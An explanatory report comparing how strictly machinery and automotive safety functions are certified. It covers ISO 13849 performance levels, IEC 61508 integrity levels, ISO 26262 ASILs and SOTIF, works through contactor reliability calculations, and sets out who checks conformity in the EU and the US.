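# Why certification rigor differs between industries that use the same automation, and what sets it

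## What certification rigor means and what might set it

Certification rigor is how much proof of safety an industry demands for a product, who checks that proof, when they check it, and what happens if it is missing. Engineers use "certification" loosely. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aircraft, rail and car engineers, applies the term even where no outside authority is involved. In this sense, a company that checks its own work and signs its own declaration is also certifying.

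Certification demands differ a great deal between industries, even when the automation is much the same. One example is the function of detecting a person in the path of something moving and stopping the motion. In a factory, a laser scanner covers the floor around a robot arm, and the motors lose power when a worker steps into that area. In a car, a camera and a radar detect a pedestrian, and a computer applies the brakes. At home, a robot vacuum cleaner stops when it meets a foot. These devices are nearly the same in basic design. *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the usual chain as a sensor, logic that evaluates the reading, and an output that stops the machine.

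The same automation works in different surroundings in each industry. *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, written by three engineers at the consultancy Reynolds & Moore and published by the Association for Advancing Automation, argues that a sensor built for a machine moving at 2 metres per second does not belong in a vehicle that can reach 67. The firm sells help with moving technology between industries, so it has some interest in making the gap look wide, but the arithmetic supports the argument. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, the slow machine stops within 30 centimetres. A car needs about 14 metres at 50 km/h and about 320 at 67 metres per second (240 km/h). Its sensor therefore has to detect people from much farther away, in rain or at night, and those people have had no training and may not know the system exists. A factory can train its workers and put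 up a fence. If a robot vacuum cleaner fails to detect someone, the likely injury is a bumped ankle.

### Four questions

How strict an industry's certification is depends on what the maker must show, who checks it, whether the check comes before or after sale, and what happens if the proof is missing or the product fails. An industry, such as the American car market, can be strict on one of these and relaxed on another.

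A new car needs no government approval in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) certifies no vehicles itself, according to its handbook for new manufacturers, *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026). The manufacturer declares that the car meets the federal safety standards, and the law requires it to use "reasonable care" in doing so. SEMA, the trade association for makers of aftermarket car parts, tells its members that they can support a certification with engineering analysis, physical tests or computer simulation. The federal standards contain test procedures, but NHTSA (2020) restated its old position that these apply to the agency's own testing and that manufacturers need not design vehicles that can undergo them.

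Oversight is much stricter once cars are on sale. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of the agency's compliance office, describes the process. The office buys new cars from ordinary dealers, so that it tests what customers would get, and sends them to independent laboratories under contract. If a car appears to fail, the agency's engineers investigate, and the manufacturer may inspect the car and question the laboratory staff. The agency usually presses for a recall. If the manufacturer will not announce one, the case can go to the agency's lawyers and a public hearing.

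The duty to fix defects covers more equipment than the federal standards do. Many pieces of vehicle equipment fall under no federal standard, so their makers have nothing to certify before selling them. But if one of these parts turns out to have a safety defect, its maker must still notify the owners and provide a remedy, usually for free.

In the European Union, a public authority must approve a car's design before anyone can buy the car. Whether Europe or America is "stricter" on cars depends on which of the four questions is meant.

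### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

Most of the vocabulary for the first question, what the maker must show, comes from functional safety. The field's central document is IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety tasks. The basic guide by IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. This definition leaves open who decides what is acceptable, and a fair amount of the difference between industries may come from different interpretations of "acceptable". Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that switches off an overheating motor provides functional safety, while insulation that withstands the heat does not, though it may protect against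 the same danger.

The guide gives an example similar to the robot cell. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. The blade is the hazard, the possible source of harm. The risk combines how bad an injury could be with how likely it is. An interlock switch cuts the motor's power and applies a brake whenever the cover rises. Analysing the hazard produces the safety function, which is the task that keeps the risk down. Here, the blade must stop within one second when somebody lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more. A risk assessment then determines how dependable this function must be. The required dependability rises with the severity of the injury, which might be a bruise or an amputated hand, and with how often workers lift the cover, which might be less than once a month or many times a day.

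A safe state is a condition a system can fall back to without danger. A blade is in one when it is at rest with its power off, and the robot arm has one too. A car on a motorway has a poorer one, since stopping in the lane creates a new hazard, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Where no safe state is available, designers have to keep the function working despite a fault, which usually means duplicate hardware and much more evidence.

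The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and occur at random times, from systematic faults, which people introduce through errors in specification or design. A relay that burns out is a random failure. If the designers of a person detector never considered someone crouching, the failure is systematic. Every unit they ship has the same fault, so adding an identical detector as a backup does not help. Software does not wear out, so its failures are all systematic.

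Engineers can quantify random failures. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, and the guide gives the blade interlock SIL 2. For a safety function that is needed more than once a year, SIL 2 means an average rate between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million. Each higher level cuts the permitted rate by a factor of ten. If a company runs a thousand of these machines for 2,000 hours a year each, they run for two million hours in total, and at the worst rate SIL 2 permits, the company should expect about two dangerous failures a year. Most of them need not hurt anyone, since a worker would also have to lift the cover before somebody notices that the interlock has failed.

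Engineers can't do the same calculation for a design mistake that nobody has found yet. According to the guide, programmable systems are usually too complex for engineers to work out every failure mode or test every behaviour. So the standard also regulates how people develop the system, including how they write and trace the specification, which techniques they use to prevent and catch errors, and how they document changes. A higher SIL requires more of this work. Much of the cost and paperwork that engineers complain about comes from these requirements. The paperwork is evidence of how the developers worked rather than a direct measurement of the product's safety.

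The integrity requirements can also change abruptly. If one system runs several safety functions, the most demanding level applies to the whole system unless the designers can show that the functions are sufficiently independent. If a single system provides all the necessary functions and needs less than SIL 1, the standard does not apply. The guide also describes functional safety as one of several methods, with safe design coming first. If a maker builds a home robot too light and slow to hurt anyone, that design removes the hazard and leaves little to prove about the sensor.

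IEC 61508 was first published between 1998 and 2000, and its current edition dates from 2010. It is deliberately generic, and industry committees have based their own standards on it or on the same ideas. Machine builders use ISO 13849, which grades safety functions by performance level. Carmakers worked from IEC 61508 until 2011, when ISO 26262 introduced a separate grading scale for cars, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A companion standard covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. Some of this divergence is intentional. According to the IEC guide, a sector standard takes account of the practice in its sector, "which can allow less complex requirements".

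The Reynolds & Moore engineers in the Association for Advancing Automation article conclude that the top grades for machines and cars are not directly equivalent, because risk models for machines include whether a person could avoid the harm, while those for cars include whether someone could control the vehicle. They say a supplier who moves a certified part from one industry to the other should expect to analyse the gaps and perhaps redo some of the evidence.

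A third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on the new general part closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The new text clarifies how artificial intelligence falls within the standard's scope, though mostly through hazard analysis and references to outside guidance. It also introduces requirements on how independent the people who carry out safety assurance must be.

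### Standards and laws

None of these standards is a law. Technical committees write them, and ignoring one is not in itself illegal. According to the foreword to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), the organisation's publications are recommendations, and the IEC issues no mark of approval and takes no responsibility for equipment declared to conform to them.

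A legislature can give a standard legal effect without making it compulsory, as the European Union does systematically. The law sets only broad "essential requirements", for instance that a machine's controls must not create a hazard. The European Commission then asks one of three European standards organisations to write the technical detail. The result becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

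Manufacturers may choose not to follow the standards, but EU-OSHA's *European standards* explains that they must then prove for themselves that the product meets the essential requirements. Few companies will want to do that when they could follow a standard instead, so the pressure to comply is probably stronger than "voluntary" suggests. The presumption also has limits. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a note from the German body that looks after workplace safety in standard-setting, warns that even a standard published in the Official Journal may not cover every necessary aspect. A company can therefore follow a standard fully and still miss a hazard.

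Companies also follow standards that the law doesn't require. IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, as the consultancy Gofore (2025) notes, yet makers of safety components often pay outside bodies such as Germany's TÜV companies to assess their products against it. Carmakers also adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily, and Delseny and colleagues mention the commercial advantage of doing so. SEMA warns parts makers that a company that ignores an industry standard for its product may face product liability claims, and that NHTSA could judge the product unsafe.

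### Who does the checking

In self-certification, the manufacturer declares conformity without outside approval before sale. This is the American system for cars, and it is also common in Europe, where the lightest procedure is called Module A. Under Module A, according to ProductIP's *Conformity assessment modules*, the manufacturer carries out the tests, compiles the technical documentation and takes responsibility for the result, and no outside body takes part. A manufacturer that self-certifies may still need extensive evidence, even if nobody outside the company examines it until something goes wrong.

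In third-party assessment, an organisation independent of the maker does the checking. A customer or the law may require it. Where EU product law requires an outside check, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) carries it out. Railways have a demanding version. According to Delseny and colleagues, an independent assessor must examine both a signalling system and its safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use, before anyone can apply for safety approval.

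Type approval goes one step further by requiring a public authority to approve the design before the maker may sell it. The approval covers the type, so the authority does not examine every car, and the cars customers drive may differ from the prototype that passed the tests. According to VDA, the German car industry association, the procedure before Regulation (EU) 2018/858 consisted mainly of testing prototypes, and the regulation obliges member states to make regular spot checks on vehicles already on the market. Europe has in effect added something like the American after-sale test to its approval before sale.

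The choice of standard can also determine who checks a product. One example is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which concerns the security of digital products rather than injuries. According to *Product categories*, from the unofficial CRA Guide, makers of one class of "important" products may self-certify if they have applied harmonised standards, but otherwise generally need an outside assessment.

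### Eight possible explanations

Eight explanations are worth testing for why the same person-detecting function meets such different demands. Several could be true together, and a single explanation might account well for what a maker has to show but poorly for who checks it.

1. Severity and exposure set the demands, so proof grows with how bad the injury could be and how many people are in its way, how often.
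2. What counts is whether a person or a safe stop can catch the failure before it hurts anyone.
3. People demand more proof when the risk falls on those who never chose it, such as pedestrians, than when it falls on those who did.
4. Rigor depends on whether anyone can measure the product's safety, because an industry can only ask for evidence that somebody is able to produce.
5. Cost and production volume decide, since a maker can spread the price of an assessment over a million units but not over ten.
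6. Accidents and the public reaction to them drive the rules, so that each industry's demands reflect its own history of disasters.
7. Liability and insurance do the work, because companies that expect to pay for failures gather proof in advance to protect themselves.
8. Companies influence the standards and laws that bind them, and the demands settle roughly where the most powerful of those companies want them.

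## Machine safeguarding: what ISO 13849 requires

A robot arm in a factory cell welds brackets. Every 20 seconds a worker steps up to load the next part, a laser scanner detects the worker's legs, and two contactors (heavy-duty relays) open and cut the power to the arm's motors. The cell's builder has to show that this stop is dependable enough. Europe has two main standards for this. IEC 62061 grades safety functions by SIL, and ISO 13849-1 grades them by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest).

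The current edition of ISO 13849-1 is the fourth, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023). It reorganised the text and expanded the parts on software and validation, but kept the levels, the categories and the main quantities. *Functional safety of machine controls* (2019), by Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues at the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains how to apply the third edition, from 2015, with dozens of worked circuits.

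For each safety function, the builder works out the required performance level, designs the hardware and software, and calculates the level the design achieves. If that falls short of the required level, the builder must improve the design. Engineers then validate the design, partly by injecting faults, such as disabling a relay, and checking that the machine still stops.

### From the injury to the required level

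The builder finds the required level by answering three questions about the hazard, assuming there is no stop, and following the answers through a branching diagram called the risk graph.

Severity (S) is either slight (S1), meaning an injury that normally heals, or serious (S2), meaning permanent injury or death. A welding arm can kill, so the cell gets S2. Frequency (F) depends on how often people enter the danger zone and how long they stay. The threshold for F2 is one entry every 15 minutes, or a twentieth of the operating time, and a worker who goes in three times a minute is far above it. The third parameter (P) is whether a person could avoid the harm. If the arm moves at moderate speed near the loading point and the worker has room to step back, the builder can choose P1, which means avoidance is possible under certain conditions. S2, F2 and P1 lead to PL d.

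Each level stands for a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from working. A fault that halts the robot for no reason reduces production but counts as safe.

| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Years of non-stop running per failure, at the worst permitted rate | Answers that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
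| a | 10 to 100 | 1.1 | S1 F1 P1 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 | S1 F1 P2, S1 F2 P1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 | S1 F2 P2, S2 F1 P1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 | S2 F1 P2, S2 F2 P1 |
| e | below 0.1 | 1,140 | S2 F2 P2 |

PL d covers the same range of dangerous failure rates as SIL 2, the level given to the blade interlock in IEC's guide. If the cell runs 16 hours a day, 240 days a year, the highest rate PL d permits is one dangerous failure in about 260 years. At that rate, a company with 260 such cells should expect about one dangerous failure a year.

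The risk graph builds two of the proposed explanations for differences in rigor into the standard. Greater severity and exposure raise the required level, and a better chance of escape lowers it. But S2, the highest severity category, covers everything from a lost finger to a death, with no separate category for a machine that could kill several people at once. The graph also doesn't count the number of people at risk separately. According to Hauke and colleagues, designers must treat repeated entries by one person the same as entries by different people.

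### Where judgement enters

Small differences in the answers can change the required level. A worker who came every 14 minutes would still put the exposure at F2, and the requirement would stay at PL d. If the visits were 16 minutes apart and brief, the builder could choose F1, which would lower the requirement to PL c and triple the highest permitted failure rate.

The choice of P used to depend largely on the designer's impression. The 2021 draft of the current edition added a scoring scheme, which ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, reproduces in *Safety of machinery* (2022). The scheme rates five factors from A (favourable) to C (unfavourable): the user's training, the speed of the moving part, the chance of getting away, the chance of noticing the danger and the complexity of the task. A single C or at least three Bs means P2. If there is no C, the designer may choose P1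 with one B or none, while two Bs leave the choice open, "depending on the specification of the machine".

In the welding cell, a trained worker who inserts a part scores A for training and for complexity. An arm speed between roughly 250 and 1,000 millimetres per second scores B. If the worker can see the arm and get away in at least half of cases, the other two factors are also A, and the result is P1. If the builder raises the speed near the loading point from 900 to 1,100 millimetres per second, the speed score becomes C. The result changes to P2, which requires PL e and lowers the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten. The table makes the choice easier to audit, but someone still has to estimate whether a worker would escape in 45 or 55 percent of cases.

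Since 2015 designers have also been able to lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely, for example because comparable machines have had few accidents. Hauke and colleagues insist that the new machine's level must not drop below that of the comparable machines, because having few accidents doesn't prove that those machines are safer than they need to be.

The builder also makes an earlier choice when defining the safety function. In one of the guide's examples, opening a guard door stops five drives. Their failure rates add up, and the total may be too high for the required level. If only two of the drives can hurt a person standing at that door, the guide recommends counting only those two, which lowers the calculated rate without any change to the machine. This is reasonable, but it shows that the rate depends on how the builder defines the safety function.

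ISO acknowledges that any method of estimating risk will show some variance because the criteria are subjective. The risk graph is optional guidance in an annex. Committees can reduce the variance by writing standards for particular kinds of machine, which may set the required performance level (PL) in advance and take precedence over the general standard. For example, a draft standard for woodworking machines required at least PL b for the tool-braking function.

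### Categories, reliability and tests

Once the required level is known, the builder chooses one of five structures, which ISO 13849-1 calls categories. They differ in what happens when a component fails.

- Category B is a single chain of sensor, logic and output, made of parts that suit their surroundings. One fault can disable the stop. It can reach PL b at most.
- Category 1 is the same chain with "well-tried" components, which have a long record in similar uses or a design that demonstrates their suitability. It can reach PL c. Microprocessors are too complex to count as well-tried.
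- Category 2 adds equipment that tests the chain at intervals. A fault that arises between tests can still disable the stop, so tests should normally be at least 100 times as frequent as demands. For the welding cell that would mean five tests a second, unless the system tests itself at each entry and reacts before the worker reaches the arm. The limit is PL d.
- Category 3 keeps the stop working after any single fault, usually by means of two channels. The system detects some faults but not all, and undetected ones can accumulate until the stop fails. It can reach PL e.
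- Category 4 also survives any single fault, and the system must detect that fault by the next demand or else tolerate an accumulation of faults. It can reach PL e too.

The two contactors in the welding cell are in series, which suits Category 3. If one contactor's contacts weld shut, the other contactor still cuts the power.

The performance level depends on the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) of each channel as well as on the category. MTTFD is a statistical average, not a guaranteed lifetime for any individual part. An MTTFD of 3 to 10 years is "low", 10 to 30 years is "medium", and 30 to 100 years is "high". A channel with an MTTFD below 3 years is unsuitable.

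Outside Category 4, designers may not use an MTTFD above 100 years, however good the parts are. In one of the guide's examples, a pneumatic valve has a calculated MTTFD of 145 years, which the designer has to enter as 100. A single channel with an MTTFD of 100 years has 1.14 dangerous failures per million hours, just over the limit of 1 for PL d. A designer therefore can't reach PL d by buying a better valve and leaving out the second channel or the tests. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report that supplements the standard, explains that the cap is there to prevent this.

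Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect. Coverage below 60 percent counts as none, from 60 to below 90 percent as low, from 90 to below 99 percent as medium, and 99 percent or more as high. Detection is useful only if the machine then reaches a safe state in time. The usual test for contactors is inexpensive and uses an auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, to show whether they opened. Hauke and colleagues credit this method with 99 percent coverage in their main example, a paper-cutting guillotine.

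Two channels help little if a single event, such as heat, dirt or a voltage surge, can disable both. Designers address these common-cause failures with a checklist of eight measures worth 100 points, and a design in Categories 2 to 4 needs at least 65. Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference earns 25 points, using different technologies in the two channels earns 20, and training the designers earns 5, with no partial points for any measure. A design that reaches 65 may assume that 2 percent of a channel's dangerous failures affect both channels at once. That figure is a convention and is not measured on the particular machine.

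### The contactor, worked through

A contactor wears out through use, so its reliability depends on how often it switches. The cell runs for 240 days a year and 16 hours a day, with one operation every 20 seconds:

240 × 16 × 3,600 ÷ 20 = 691,200 operations a year

The other input is B10D, the number of operations by which 10 percent of the parts have failed dangerously. The standard's typical value for a contactor at its rated load is 1.3 million. Dividing this by 691,200 gives 1.88 years, the time by which one contactor in ten will have failed dangerously. The mean time to dangerous failure is then:

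MTTFD = B10D ÷ (0.1 × operations per year) = 1,300,000 ÷ 69,120 ≈ 18.8 years

The factor 0.1 comes from a simplification. Parts that wear out rarely fail early and then fail in large numbers, but the method uses a constant failure rate, set so that 10 percent have failed after 1.88 years. This rate is a cautious estimate until then but too optimistic afterwards, so the factory must replace the contactor after about 1.9 years, even though its calculated mean time to dangerous failure is almost 19 years.

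The guide works through an example of a similar contactor, with the same B10D, that switches once every two minutes on a woodworking machine for 300 eight-hour days a year. That makes 72,000 operations a year, an MTTFD of 180 years and replacement after 18. The results differ from the welding cell's only because of the workload. B10D was 2 million in the 2006 edition, but the committee lowered it after deciding that about three quarters of a contactor's failures are dangerous, not half. With the old value, the welding cell's contactor would have come out at 29 years.

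An MTTFD of 18.8 years is "medium". In Category 3, this gives PL c with low diagnostic coverage and PL d with medium coverage, so the pair of contactors needs medium coverage to meet the cell's requirement of PL d.

A rough calculation shows why the tests matter so much. One contactor fails dangerously about 6.1 times per million hours. At 2 percent, common causes disable both contactors 0.12 times per million hours. The other way to lose the stop is for one contactor to fail without detection and the second to fail later. If λ is the failure rate of one contactor, DC the diagnostic coverage and T the period over which an undetected fault can persist, the rate for this is approximately:

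(1 − DC) × λ² × T

The standard's simplified method assumes 20 years for T. With 60 percent coverage, the formula gives 2.6 dangerous failures per million hours, or 2.7 with the common-cause part added, which is in the band for PL c. With 90 percent coverage, it gives 0.65, or 0.77 with the common-cause part, which is in the band for PL d. The formula somewhat overstates the risk, but the levels agree.

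The contactors are only the last part of the safety function. The failure rates of the scanner and the safety controller are added to theirs, and the total has to stay below 1 per million hours. On these rough figures, the contactors leave a bit less than a quarter of that allowance for the other two parts. The insurers' institute offers a free program, SISTEMA, that does this arithmetic, so the calculation itself costs a small firm little.

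### What the 2026 technical report adds

The simplified method uses fixed assumptions for quantities that differ between real machines. It assumes that a machine is used for 20 years and that 2 percent of failures have a common cause, and it averages two unequal channels into one value. ISO/TR 13849-3, which ISO published in March 2026, gives formulas that let designers enter their own values. The formulas come from Markov models, which describe a system as moving between states, such as "both channels work", "one has failed unnoticed" and "both have failed", with a rate for each move. The standard's chart also came from Markov models, but its users could not change the assumptions.

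The difference could matter for the welding cell. According to ISO, if a machine undergoes a complete proof test at regular intervals, its designer may use that interval in place of the full period of use. Replacing both contactors together every 1.9 years is arguably at least as effective as a proof test, since it removes any undetected fault in either one. With 1.9 years for T, the rough formula gives about 0.36 per million hours at low coverage. The two contactors would then reach PL d, whereas the simplified method gives PL c.

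The new formulas also keep the MTTFD values of unequal channels separate. If one channel has an MTTFD of 18.8 years and the other 100, the averaging formula in the standard treats both as having about 69.

The technical report is optional and does not change the rest of the standard, including the 100-year cap. ISO also acknowledges that different accepted methods produce different PFH values for the same system, and that the equations in IEC 62061 are in some cases very conservative. A PFH with two decimal places therefore looks more exact than it is, and the broad bands probably reflect its precision better.

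### What the figure leaves out

PFH covers only random hardware failures. If the builder mounts the scanner at a height where it misses a kneeling worker, or so close to the arm that the arm can't stop in time, the calculated PFH stays the same. Hauke and colleagues write that if designers overlook something fundamental, even the best failure probabilities "are of no benefit". They also point to workers who defeat protective devices, often because the devices get in the way of the job. The 2023 edition has a clause on reducing the motivation to do this, but the PFH formula has no term for defeated devices.

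The input data can also be limited. A laboratory may test as few as seven pneumatic valves and use the first failure to approximate the point at which 10 percent have failed. Where nobody knows what share of failures is dangerous, the usual assumption is half.

For software, ISO 13849-1 regulates the development process, as IEC 61508 does. Developers write a specification, design the program from it, code it, and test each stage against the corresponding part of the design. For PL a and b, a basic set of measures is enough. At PL c, a programmer may write the specification and have a colleague review it. At PL e, the project manager may need to write it, with a more independent reviewer, such as the person in charge of the hardware. For PL d and e, reviewers should also trace how data and control pass through the code, and testing must be more extensive.

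The rules also depend on the programming language. Builders usually program a safety controller in a restricted graphical language, which limits the mistakes they can make. If they use a general-purpose language such as C, they must meet the stricter requirements for embedded software.

These rules reduce errors, but nobody can say by how much for a given program. The guide cites estimates of about 25 errors per thousand lines of code in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software, but gives no figure for how many would be dangerous.

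### Who checks

Most machine builders in the EU certify their own work. The Machinery Directive requires them to compile a technical file containing the drawings, risk assessment, calculations and test results, and to sign a declaration of conformity.

The directive applies stricter rules to a minority of products, including certain saws and presses. Their makers may still declare conformity themselves if they have followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the design or approve the maker's quality system. The regulation that succeeds the directive has separate provisions for safety components that rely on machine learning.

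The scanner has usually had more outside scrutiny than the cell around it. Hauke and colleagues note that safety components with embedded software, such as light curtains and safety controllers, are generally certified, often against the much more demanding software part of IEC 61508. The cell's builder takes the scanner's PL and PFH from the data sheet and doesn't need to know how it works inside.

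This division of labour fits the explanation based on cost and volume, since a scanner may sell in thousands while the builder makes a single cell. It would also make sense on safety grounds alone, since a design error in a popular scanner would affect every cell that uses it. Certification of the parts doesn't cover how the builder combines them. Someone who enters the wrong protective field in a certified scanner creates a dangerous systematic failure, and in most cases only the builder's own validation could catch it before a worker is exposed to the hazard.

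### Why this industry can demand numbers

The stop in a robot cell is unusually easy to quantify, mainly because standing still is usually safe. The designer only has to ensure that the power goes off, and can arrange the circuit so that a broken wire or a power cut has the same effect. A contactor stays open when its coil has no current, but a transistor can start conducting because of an internal fault, so electronics need additional channels and tests. A vertical axis is an exception because it may fall when its motor loses power. It therefore needs a brake, which becomes part of the safety function.

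The functions are also simple and similar. In the experience of Hauke and colleagues since 1985, a few basic structures cover most machine controls, and systems with more than two channels are extremely rare, so one chart can serve for most of them. Contactors and valves wear out after a countable number of operations, so a laboratory can test them until they fail in a reasonable time. Some of the simplicity is a matter of convention, because designers may rule out certain faults as too improbable to consider. According to the guide, some safe control systems would not be achievable at reasonable expense without these exclusions.

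All this supports the idea that an industry demands whatever proof can be produced, but that can't be the whole explanation, because machine builders did without failure probabilities for years. The European standard of 1996, EN 954-1, graded controls by category alone. ISO 13849-1 added failure probabilities only in its 2006 edition, though stopping a motor was no harder to measure in 1996. One likely reason for the change is that machines had come to combine different technologies, which categories compare poorly. A simple hydraulic control in Category 1 can be about as safe as an electronic one in Category 3 because its parts are so reliable. With a failure rate for each part, a builder could add the rates for a light curtain, a programmable controller and a hydraulic valve to get one figure for the whole stop.

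## Cars: what ISO 26262 and SOTIF require

A false alarm from the welding cell's scanner stops production for a few seconds. If a car brakes hard on a busy road because its camera has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian, the driver behind may run into it. A carmaker therefore has to show both that emergency braking works when a pedestrian is in the way and that it stays off when nobody is there, although improving one can make the other worse.

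ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as when a braking computer freezes or a programming error blocks the brake command. *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes*, BSI's British edition of one part of the standard, excludes the "nominal performance" of such systems from its scope. The standard therefore doesn't cover a camera that works as designed but can't see well enough in the dark. Carmakers deal with that problem under ISO 21448, the companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

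### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways a function could malfunction, pair each with the driving situations where it would be dangerous, and rate every pair on three scales.

- Severity (S) runs from S0, no injuries, through S1 (light or moderate) and S2 (severe, but the victim will probably survive) to S3 (survival uncertain, or death).
- Exposure (E) is how often a car gets into the situation, whether or not anything fails. For most drivers, E1 means less than once a year, E2 a few times a year, E3 once a month or more, and E4 almost every trip. E0 is for situations too rare to consider.
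- Controllability (C) is how likely the driver or someone else involved is to prevent the harm. At C1 at least 99 percent of people could do so, at C2 at least 90 percent, and at C3 fewer than 90 percent. C0 means that the event is controllable in general.

A table in the standard converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) reproduces the table by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. If the sum is 6 or less, or any rating is zero, the result is QM ("quality management"), and ordinary engineering practice is enough. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, half result in QM, and only S3 with E4 and C3 results in ASIL D.

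Neighbouring classes of exposure and controllability differ very roughly by a factor of ten, so adding the class numbers is a crude way of multiplying probabilities.

Suppose that emergency braking fails to respond to a pedestrian. The ratings below are illustrations, not any carmaker's own figures.

| Illustration | S | E | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed braking, attentive driver | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | A |
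| The same, with only exposure raised | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| The same, with only controllability lost | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
| Missed braking, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

An attentive driver brakes for most pedestrians without help, so the system matters only when someone steps out at short notice. That happens perhaps once a month, and even then the driver can usually brake. In a driverless car, the system has to brake for every pedestrian, which it needs to do on almost every trip, and nobody on board can step in. The loss of a driver who can intervene accounts for two of the three steps from ASIL A to ASIL D, and the greater exposure accounts for the other.

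ISO 26262's use of controllability supports the explanation that rigor depends on whether a person can catch the failure. Controllability can change an ASIL by two steps or remove it. Machine builders also consider the chance of escape, but in ISO 13849 it changes the required performance level by only one step. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA of systems that keep a car in its lane, also supports this explanation, because some hazards received different ASILs depending on how far the driving was automated.

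The C1 rating in the first row is open to dispute. Carmakers fit emergency braking because drivers sometimes overlook pedestrians. If only 95 percent of drivers would brake in time, the rating would be C2 and the result ASIL B. To help with the ratings, Germany's VDA publishes tables of exposure values, and SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives a method and sample results for systems that control a vehicle's motion. But *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), another study for NHTSA, concluded that the industry's exposure and controllability ratings would benefit from more data from purpose-built experiments. It also suggested that, for software, severity alone could be the measure of risk, much as it is in aviation.

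The controllability scale is harder to apply to driverless cars. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability potentially problematic for vehicles with no one aboard. Rating every event C3 is simple, but it ignores factors such as a car's ability to hand control to a backup system. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes supporting the C rating with fault-injection tests and observer studies, so that a reviewer could trace it to evidence.

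### Braking for nothing

Braking when it shouldn't can receive a higher ASIL than failing to brake. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the whole safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system they built in a simulator. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can brake. "Ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, could also be fatal, and they judged that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. If ghost braking gets S2, E4 and C3, again as an illustration, the sum is 9, which gives ASIL C. In a car with an attentive driver, preventing unwanted braking can therefore require more proof than making sure the brakes respond.

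Designers often reduce this burden by limiting what the automation can do. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. At Level 3, the driver must take over when asked. The paper compares this system with an ordinary lane-keeping aid. If the lane-keeping aid steered violently, the driver could not control the car even with both hands on the wheel, so preventing this requires ASIL D. A simple limit on steering force is enough to prevent it and needs no camera. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, so they usually rate only QM. Lane recognition, the complicated part of the system, therefore needs very little proof under ISO 26262.

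### Hardware, software and reviewers

Once engineers know the ASIL, ISO 26262 sets three targets for random hardware failures.

| ASIL | Highest rate of dangerous failures per hour | Single-point fault metric, at least | Latent fault metric, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no target | no target | no target |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 90% | 60% |
| C | 1 in 10 million | 97% | 80% |
| D | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 90% |

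The ASIL B figures are recommendations. The highest dangerous failure rate allowed for ASIL D is a tenth of that for PL e in machinery, but there are also far more cars on the road. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, the ASIL D limit permits about three dangerous failures a year across the fleet, and the limit for B and C permits 30. Schildbach adds that finished systems usually fail far less often than their targets allow, and that the targets would not be low enough for the public to accept automated vehicles.

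The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that comes from faults that cannot defeat the safety function on their own. The latent fault metric is the share of those faults, by failure rate, that do not stay hidden, for instance because a self-test or the driver notices them. If the parts of a braking system together have 1,000 failures per billion hours, ASIL D allows at most 10 to come from faults that defeat the function on their own, and at most 99 of the other 990 to stay hidden. At ASIL B, the limits are 100 and 360. Because both metrics are ratios, more reliable parts do not improve them unless the design also changes, which is much the same effect as that of the 100-year cap in ISO 13849.

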